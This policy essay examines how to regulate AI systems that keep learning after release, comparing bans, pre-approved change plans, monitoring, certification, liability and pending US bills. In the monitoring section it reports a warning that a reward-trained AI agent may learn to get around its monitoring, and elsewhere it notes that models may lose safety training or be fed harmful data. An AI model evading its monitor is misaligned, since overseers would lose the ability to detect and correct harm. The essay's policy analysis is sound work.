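Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm its system causes, but it does not guarantee that anyone tests a learned change before it reaches people. Governments can leave testing and monitoring to each company's judgement or require them by law. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to US Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments, like those in the White House accord, cover only what the companies allow.

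Adaptive systems strengthen this argument. Trying out an adaptive product before buying it, unlike trying out a locked one, doesn't show how it will behave after it changes. A company that tests every update also risks falling behind a rival that does not, unless the law requires both to do it. The main argument against requiring oversight is that software changes faster than legislation, so a detailed rule may tie companies to outdated methods. How serious this problem is depends on the form of the rule.

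### Forbidding learning after release

The simplest rule would let makers sell only locked systems. The product in use would always be the one that was approved, and an investigator could rerun a harmful case years later. The rule would be easy to enforce, since inspectors would only have to check that the software's digest had not changed. China's ban on medical devices that learn in use follows this approach.

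The main objection to a ban is that a locked system gets worse as the world changes. Supporters can reply that the maker may still retrain the system and apply for a new approval. This is a good answer where conditions change slowly. But if each approval takes six months, every new version is at least six months out of date when it arrives. That delay might matter little for software that reads X-rays, but it would leave a bank's fraud detector trained to detect methods that criminals had already abandoned.

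A ban would also have to define learning. A definition limited to changes in the weights would leave the same loophole as the EU's rules on planned learning. If the definition also included memory, the ban would cover an assistant that remembers its user's nut allergy, even though remembering it makes the assistant safer. A ban is easiest to defend for systems whose mistakes are severe and for which the correct answers become known too late to guide learning.

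### Allowing only changes approved in advance

A less drastic rule would allow learning within limits that a regulator had approved, as predetermined change control plans do. Its main advantage is that the maker must choose its tests before seeing the results. The usual objection is that makers cannot foresee everything an innovative system will learn. Few US device makers have used these plans so far.

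A plan can limit what a system does without predicting what it will learn. An insulin app could have a maximum dose that no update may change, and a pricing system could have a maximum daily price increase. This works when someone can describe the dangerous behaviour in advance, but much less well for a chatbot, because nobody can write a short list of all the harmful answers it might give. The plan also needs an independent reviewer, because a provider that approves its own plan, as many can under the EU AI Act, has a reason to set loose limits.

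### Requiring continuous monitoring

Monitoring can detect changes that nobody predicted, including changes in the conditions around a locked system. But it usually detects them only after some people have been harmed, so it is a poor choice as the only safeguard when a single error can kill.

Reed and colleagues point out that regulation, like liability, can give firms a reason not to look for faults, especially if they would find them too late to prevent the harm. A legislator can reduce this incentive by making failure to monitor an offence, whether or not anyone was harmed. The law would also have to set a tolerance and a maximum delay, which the EU AI Act does not. Reed and colleagues also warn that an AI agent trained on rewards may learn to get around its monitoring, so the monitor should run where the agent cannot change it.

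### Treating learning as research on patients

Another proposal, for medicine only, would treat learning in use as research. An ethics committee would review the system before it learned from anyone, and patients would normally have to give informed consent.

The argument depends on a traditional distinction in medical ethics between treatment, which aims to help the individual patient, and research, which aims to produce general knowledge. A patient whose scan trains a diagnostic tool would usually have received the same result from a locked copy, so the learning mainly benefits other people. If training the first version on patients' data was research, so is training that continues after release.

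The maker also has interests that can conflict with the patient's. Its product improves as more people use it, and patients with rare conditions provide especially useful data. The maker might encourage hospitals to use the tool on patients who do not need it, or to order extra examinations just to get correct answers for training. The proposal makes an exception for a device that learns only to help its own user, such as an implant that predicts one person's seizures. The exception ends if the maker uses what the device learns to improve other people's devices.

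The main objection is cost. Hospitals often use diagnostic software without a formal consent procedure, and requiring written consent from every patient could make learning uneconomic. Hospitals also carry out similar projects as quality improvement, which often avoids research review. Supporters of the proposal reply that ethics committees can accept oral consent, or waive consent when the risk is low. They concede that "quality improvement" is a much more plausible description when a tool learns from one hospital's patients to help that hospital than when the maker pools data from many hospitals to improve the product for everyone.

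A compromise would allow learning in a small number of devices, treat it as research, and send the updated versions to the other devices later. If five of 100 hospitals took part and each supplied 200 confirmed cases a month, the system would learn from 1,000 cases a month instead of the 20,000 that all 100 would supply. Learning would be slower, but the other 95 hospitals would receive only versions that someone had already studied.

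Consent is only a partial solution, because an update may harm people who did not supply the data. A patient who agrees to share a scan cannot consent for another patient whose tumour the updated tool later misses. Refusals could also skew the data, for instance if older patients refused more often. Ethical review would protect patients from being used unfairly, but someone would still have to test each new version.

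Pooled learning is harder to justify because a shared model can improve on average while getting worse for a minority of patients. An ethics committee would have to decide whether it is fair to ask patients to take risks for an update that may worsen care for people like them.

### Certifying systems and penalising uncertified ones

In a 2016 article, Scherer proposed an approach between a ban and relying on liability alone. A new US agency would certify AI systems as safe, but companies could still sell uncertified ones. A victim harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence to win compensation. The makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and the victim could claim the full amount from any of them.

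A company seeking a certificate would have to give the agency its complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. If a victim won a case over a certified system but every liable company was insolvent, a public fund would pay. After any successful negligence claim over a certified design, the agency would publish a report like those published after air accidents.

New versions of a certified system would go through a faster review, perhaps modelled on the US route for generic drugs. If a product changed without review and then caused harm, a judge would hold a pretrial hearing to decide whether it still matched a certified version. If it did not, the judge would identify the point at which it stopped matching, and that point would separate the companies with limited liability from those with strict liability.

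This works well when one company certifies a model and another retrains it. It is harder to apply to a system that learns a little every day, because there may be no clear point at which it departs from the certified version. The agency could solve this by certifying a range of behaviour. For example, a certificate could allow the system's answers to differ from the certified version's in up to 5% of test cases. With daily snapshots, an investigator could find the first day the system exceeded that limit. Scherer would let the agency restrict certificates to particular settings or safety procedures, so a certificate could also require the snapshots.

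Two details of Scherer's proposal would need to change for adaptive systems. A designer would lose its protection if it sold the system to distributors or retailers without forbidding them to modify it, a rule poorly suited to a product meant to be retrained. Systems already in commercial use 12 months before the law passed would also be presumed exempt, but an exempt system that kept learning could become very different from the one originally exempted. The agency could, however, set up a separate review for risky older systems.

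A stronger objection is that a rich company could sell a dangerous system without a certificate and treat paying compensation as a business cost. Scherer accepts that strict approval before sale, like the FDA's for drugs, might be necessary if AI poses a catastrophic risk.

### Relying on liability alone

A government could also set no special rules and let injured people sue. Officials would then not have to predict how a system will learn. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to choose the cheapest effective precautions, and it usually knows its product better than a regulator does.

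However, victims may not be able to win. Scherer warns that a court could treat what a system encountered after release as a "superseding cause", an event that breaks the legal link between the designer's conduct and the harm. The designer would then escape liability because the system kept learning, the feature that made the product attractive. The EU's new product liability directive largely closes this gap for injuries and property damage by keeping makers strictly liable for defects that arise under their control.

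Some regulators already hold organisations responsible for results, even when software made the decision. Reed and colleagues describe the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system, which marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence on the grounds that an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for using it. Reed and colleagues add that, in practice, regulators tend to soften such duties for firms that followed official guidance.

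Even strict liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would save money by skipping a $200 million precaution that removed the whole risk. Compulsory insurance, which Scherer mentions as an alternative, would help with moderate risks. An insurer would probably demand testing and records before covering a system that learns, which would amount to private oversight. But probably no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss.

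### Why general-purpose models are harder to regulate

Wilf-Townsend argues that learning after release would undermine the usual ways of regulating general-purpose models. For instance, laws that cover models based on their training compute could miss a model that gained dangerous abilities by learning from its users.

Legislators can partly correct this by counting later training. The original version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A model that began with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and used another 10²³ each day would reach the threshold after 100 days. But learning that a customer ran on its own computers might not count. A model can also change considerably with very little training, as the self-editing experiments showed.

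Tests before release have a similar weakness, because they measure only what a model can do on the day of the test. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model that could slowly acquire dangerous biological skills while working in a university or drug company laboratory, without anyone intending it. Users might also gradually weaken safeguards that worked when the developer tested them.

For reasons like these, some experts want to regulate AI companies as organisations, looking at their policies and staff as well as their models. Wilf-Townsend sees many reasons to support this approach but warns that learning after release could weaken it too. A developer can follow excellent procedures before release and then lose control of how its model changes.

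How well rules aimed at the developer work depends heavily on where the model runs. If the developer hosts every user's copy on its own servers, it can still test the copies, limit what they learn or reset them, so the rules should remain mostly effective. If the model learns on a user's own computer, the developer may not be able to do any of this.

Goemans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after considering a wider set of changes, including better tools and longer reasoning. They warn that a safe model that keeps learning could become unsafe if someone deliberately feeds it harmful data or if it accidentally loses its safety training. They would keep tests of the underlying model and add oversight of the products built on it, the companies involved, interacting agents and the cloud services that run them.

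Critics could reply that the underlying model still determines most of what a product can do. Goemans and colleagues answer that as ordinary models improve, more people can make them dangerously capable by adding to them. They admit that several of their suggestions may be impractical. Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if some responsibility moved to the companies that build on its models. However, Goemans and colleagues still expect developers to assess the risks of those models.

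### Overseeing copies, users or the learning process

Wilf-Townsend considers several ways to adapt regulation. A regulator could examine individual copies of a model. If a developer had ten million copies and tested each with 1,000 questions, every round would require ten billion answers. Testing a random sample would take far fewer. If 0.1% of the copies had become dangerous, about 10,000 people would have one, and a random sample of 3,000 copies would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If it did, the regulator would know there was a problem, but not which of the other copies shared it.

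Another possibility is to put duties on users. Reed and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems, among other things, to follow the provider's instructions, provide competent human oversight and suspend a system when they have reason to think it poses a risk. A bank can reasonably carry out such duties, but a private person who uses an assistant to plan meals cannot check it for dangerous chemical knowledge. Wilf-Townsend notes that liability may not deter users who deliberately train a model to do harm, because they may be hard to find or unable to pay.

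The regulator could instead control how developers allow their models to change. It might allow a model to learn a user's writing style but require the developer to keep a separate, locked filter for dangerous requests. It might also limit how far any copy may move from the baseline version before the developer has to retest or reset it. This seems the best starting point for hosted models, since the developer can apply one limit to every copy without relying on users' expertise. But anyone with an open-weight model, whose weights are public, could remove the limit. Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether developers will be able to permit some kinds of learning and block others.

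### The privacy cost

Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could raise privacy concerns. A personal assistant may learn about its user's health, marriage and finances, and someone who inspects it could learn the same things. Monitoring the conversations that change the assistant would be even more intrusive.

Goemans and colleagues discuss how cloud providers could look for misuse while protecting privacy. Software could scan the activity of a limited group of customers and keep only the records that a very accurate detector had flagged. Even such a detector would expose many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 100,000 harmless conversations. If another 100 were dangerous and it caught them all, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

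Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest combining signals. A provider might open the records only if a customer's activity was flagged and coincided with an unusual jump in computing. If 1% of the harmless flagged cases also showed such a jump, the number exposed would fall from 100,000 to 1,000. This could help against someone who uses a model to search for software flaws on a large scale, but not with an assistant that had gradually become biased, because it would use no more computing than before. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially possible.

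Testing is less intrusive than reading conversations. A developer could send standard test questions to each copy, have software score the answers, and restore a failing copy to an earlier version without anyone seeing what the user had written. These tests would find faults that the questions covered but miss harmful behaviour that appears only in response to the user's own history.

### Proposals before the US Congress

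None of the main US proposals for regulating the most advanced models is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the original FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Does it reach changes after release? | Who would inspect | Status in early December 2026 |
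|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, for significant changes in how a model is deployed | A third-party auditor each year, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Unclear | Independent verification organisations | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear, since approval comes before release | Independent verification organisations | Not law |
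| SAFE AI Act | Partly, through liability and limits on growing capabilities | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses the term "substantial modification" differently from the EU. In the bill, the term covers a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as a new fine-tuning capability. A developer that switched on learning from users would therefore probably have made a substantial modification. The changes the model then learned might not count, because the developer would still be deploying it in the same way. The bill would give the regulator 180 days to write detailed criteria, which could settle the question.

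The July bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An insurance tool that learned to discriminate would fall outside this definition. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward the revised version, which Hashim and colleagues call the least prescriptive of the three current proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

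Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the government strong control over the first version, but its control over later versions of an adaptive model would depend on whether learned changes could count as new releases. Requiring approval for every update would give developers little reason to let models learn, while exempting all updates could soon leave everyone using versions the government had not approved.

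Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. Under the draft, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which should include at least some learned behaviour. The draft would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues link this power to AI that does AI research, but the center might also be able to use it for a model that gained abilities from its users.

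The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. A product updated every five hours would go through more than 2,600 versions in that time.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the same center to track how AI systems develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. That is different from a product learning from its customers. No proposal in Congress is publicly known to contain a rule specifically for continual learning. The EU AI Act explicitly mentions systems that continue to learn, but its rules on them do not yet apply.

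### Which form suits which system

The right form of oversight depends on how often a system changes, how soon anyone can tell whether its outputs were right, and who is harmed when they are wrong. Three hypothetical systems illustrate how much these conditions vary.

| | Hospital tool retrained yearly | Advertising system that learns hourly | Assistant that adapts to each user |
|---|---|---|---|
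| New versions | 1 a year | 8,760 a year | Potentially millions a day |
| When results are known | Often after months | Within hours, for who saw an advertisement | Sometimes never |
| Typical harm | A missed diagnosis | A group sees fewer advertisements for housing | One person's copy gives dangerous advice |
| Most suitable main rule | Changes approved in advance | Monitoring against fixed targets | Limits on learning, with tests of copies |

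For the hospital tool, a regulator should approve a plan for future changes and require the maker to test each version on recent patients before release. With one update a year, the cost is modest and there is time for an independent review. The maker could also ask an ethics committee to approve its collection of patient data. Monitoring should continue between updates but should not be the main safeguard, because doctors may need months to confirm that the tool missed a disease.

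The same rule would be useless for the advertising system. A reviewer who spent one day on each version would need 24 years to review one year's versions. A ban on learning would stop the system from responding to new advertisements and changing tastes. Liability alone would not work well either, because a woman who never sees an advertisement for a flat does not know she has lost anything and is unlikely to sue.

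Here the regulator can measure results quickly, so it should set targets for them, as the housing settlement with Meta did. These targets should use shorter periods than the settlement's and include a count of the people reached in each group. The company should still need approval for a few planned changes, such as a new way of selecting an audience.

A safety target based on the average across all copies would be dangerous for the personal assistant. If 90% of ten million copies had to pass a safety test, one million people could have a copy that failed. Approving every learned change is impossible, and closely monitoring every conversation would sacrifice too much privacy. The developer should instead have to limit what the assistant can learn, keep the most important safeguards outside the part that learns, and give users a simple way to reset the assistant. The developer should also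 run automatic tests on every hosted copy and let an outside auditor check a random sample. Strict liability would give the developer another reason to look for faults that the tests do not cover.

Even test results can reveal private information about a user. A copy that starts to fail questions about suicide may have learned from a user who often talks about it. The developer should use such a result to repair the copy, and keep the result only as long as the user might need it as evidence.
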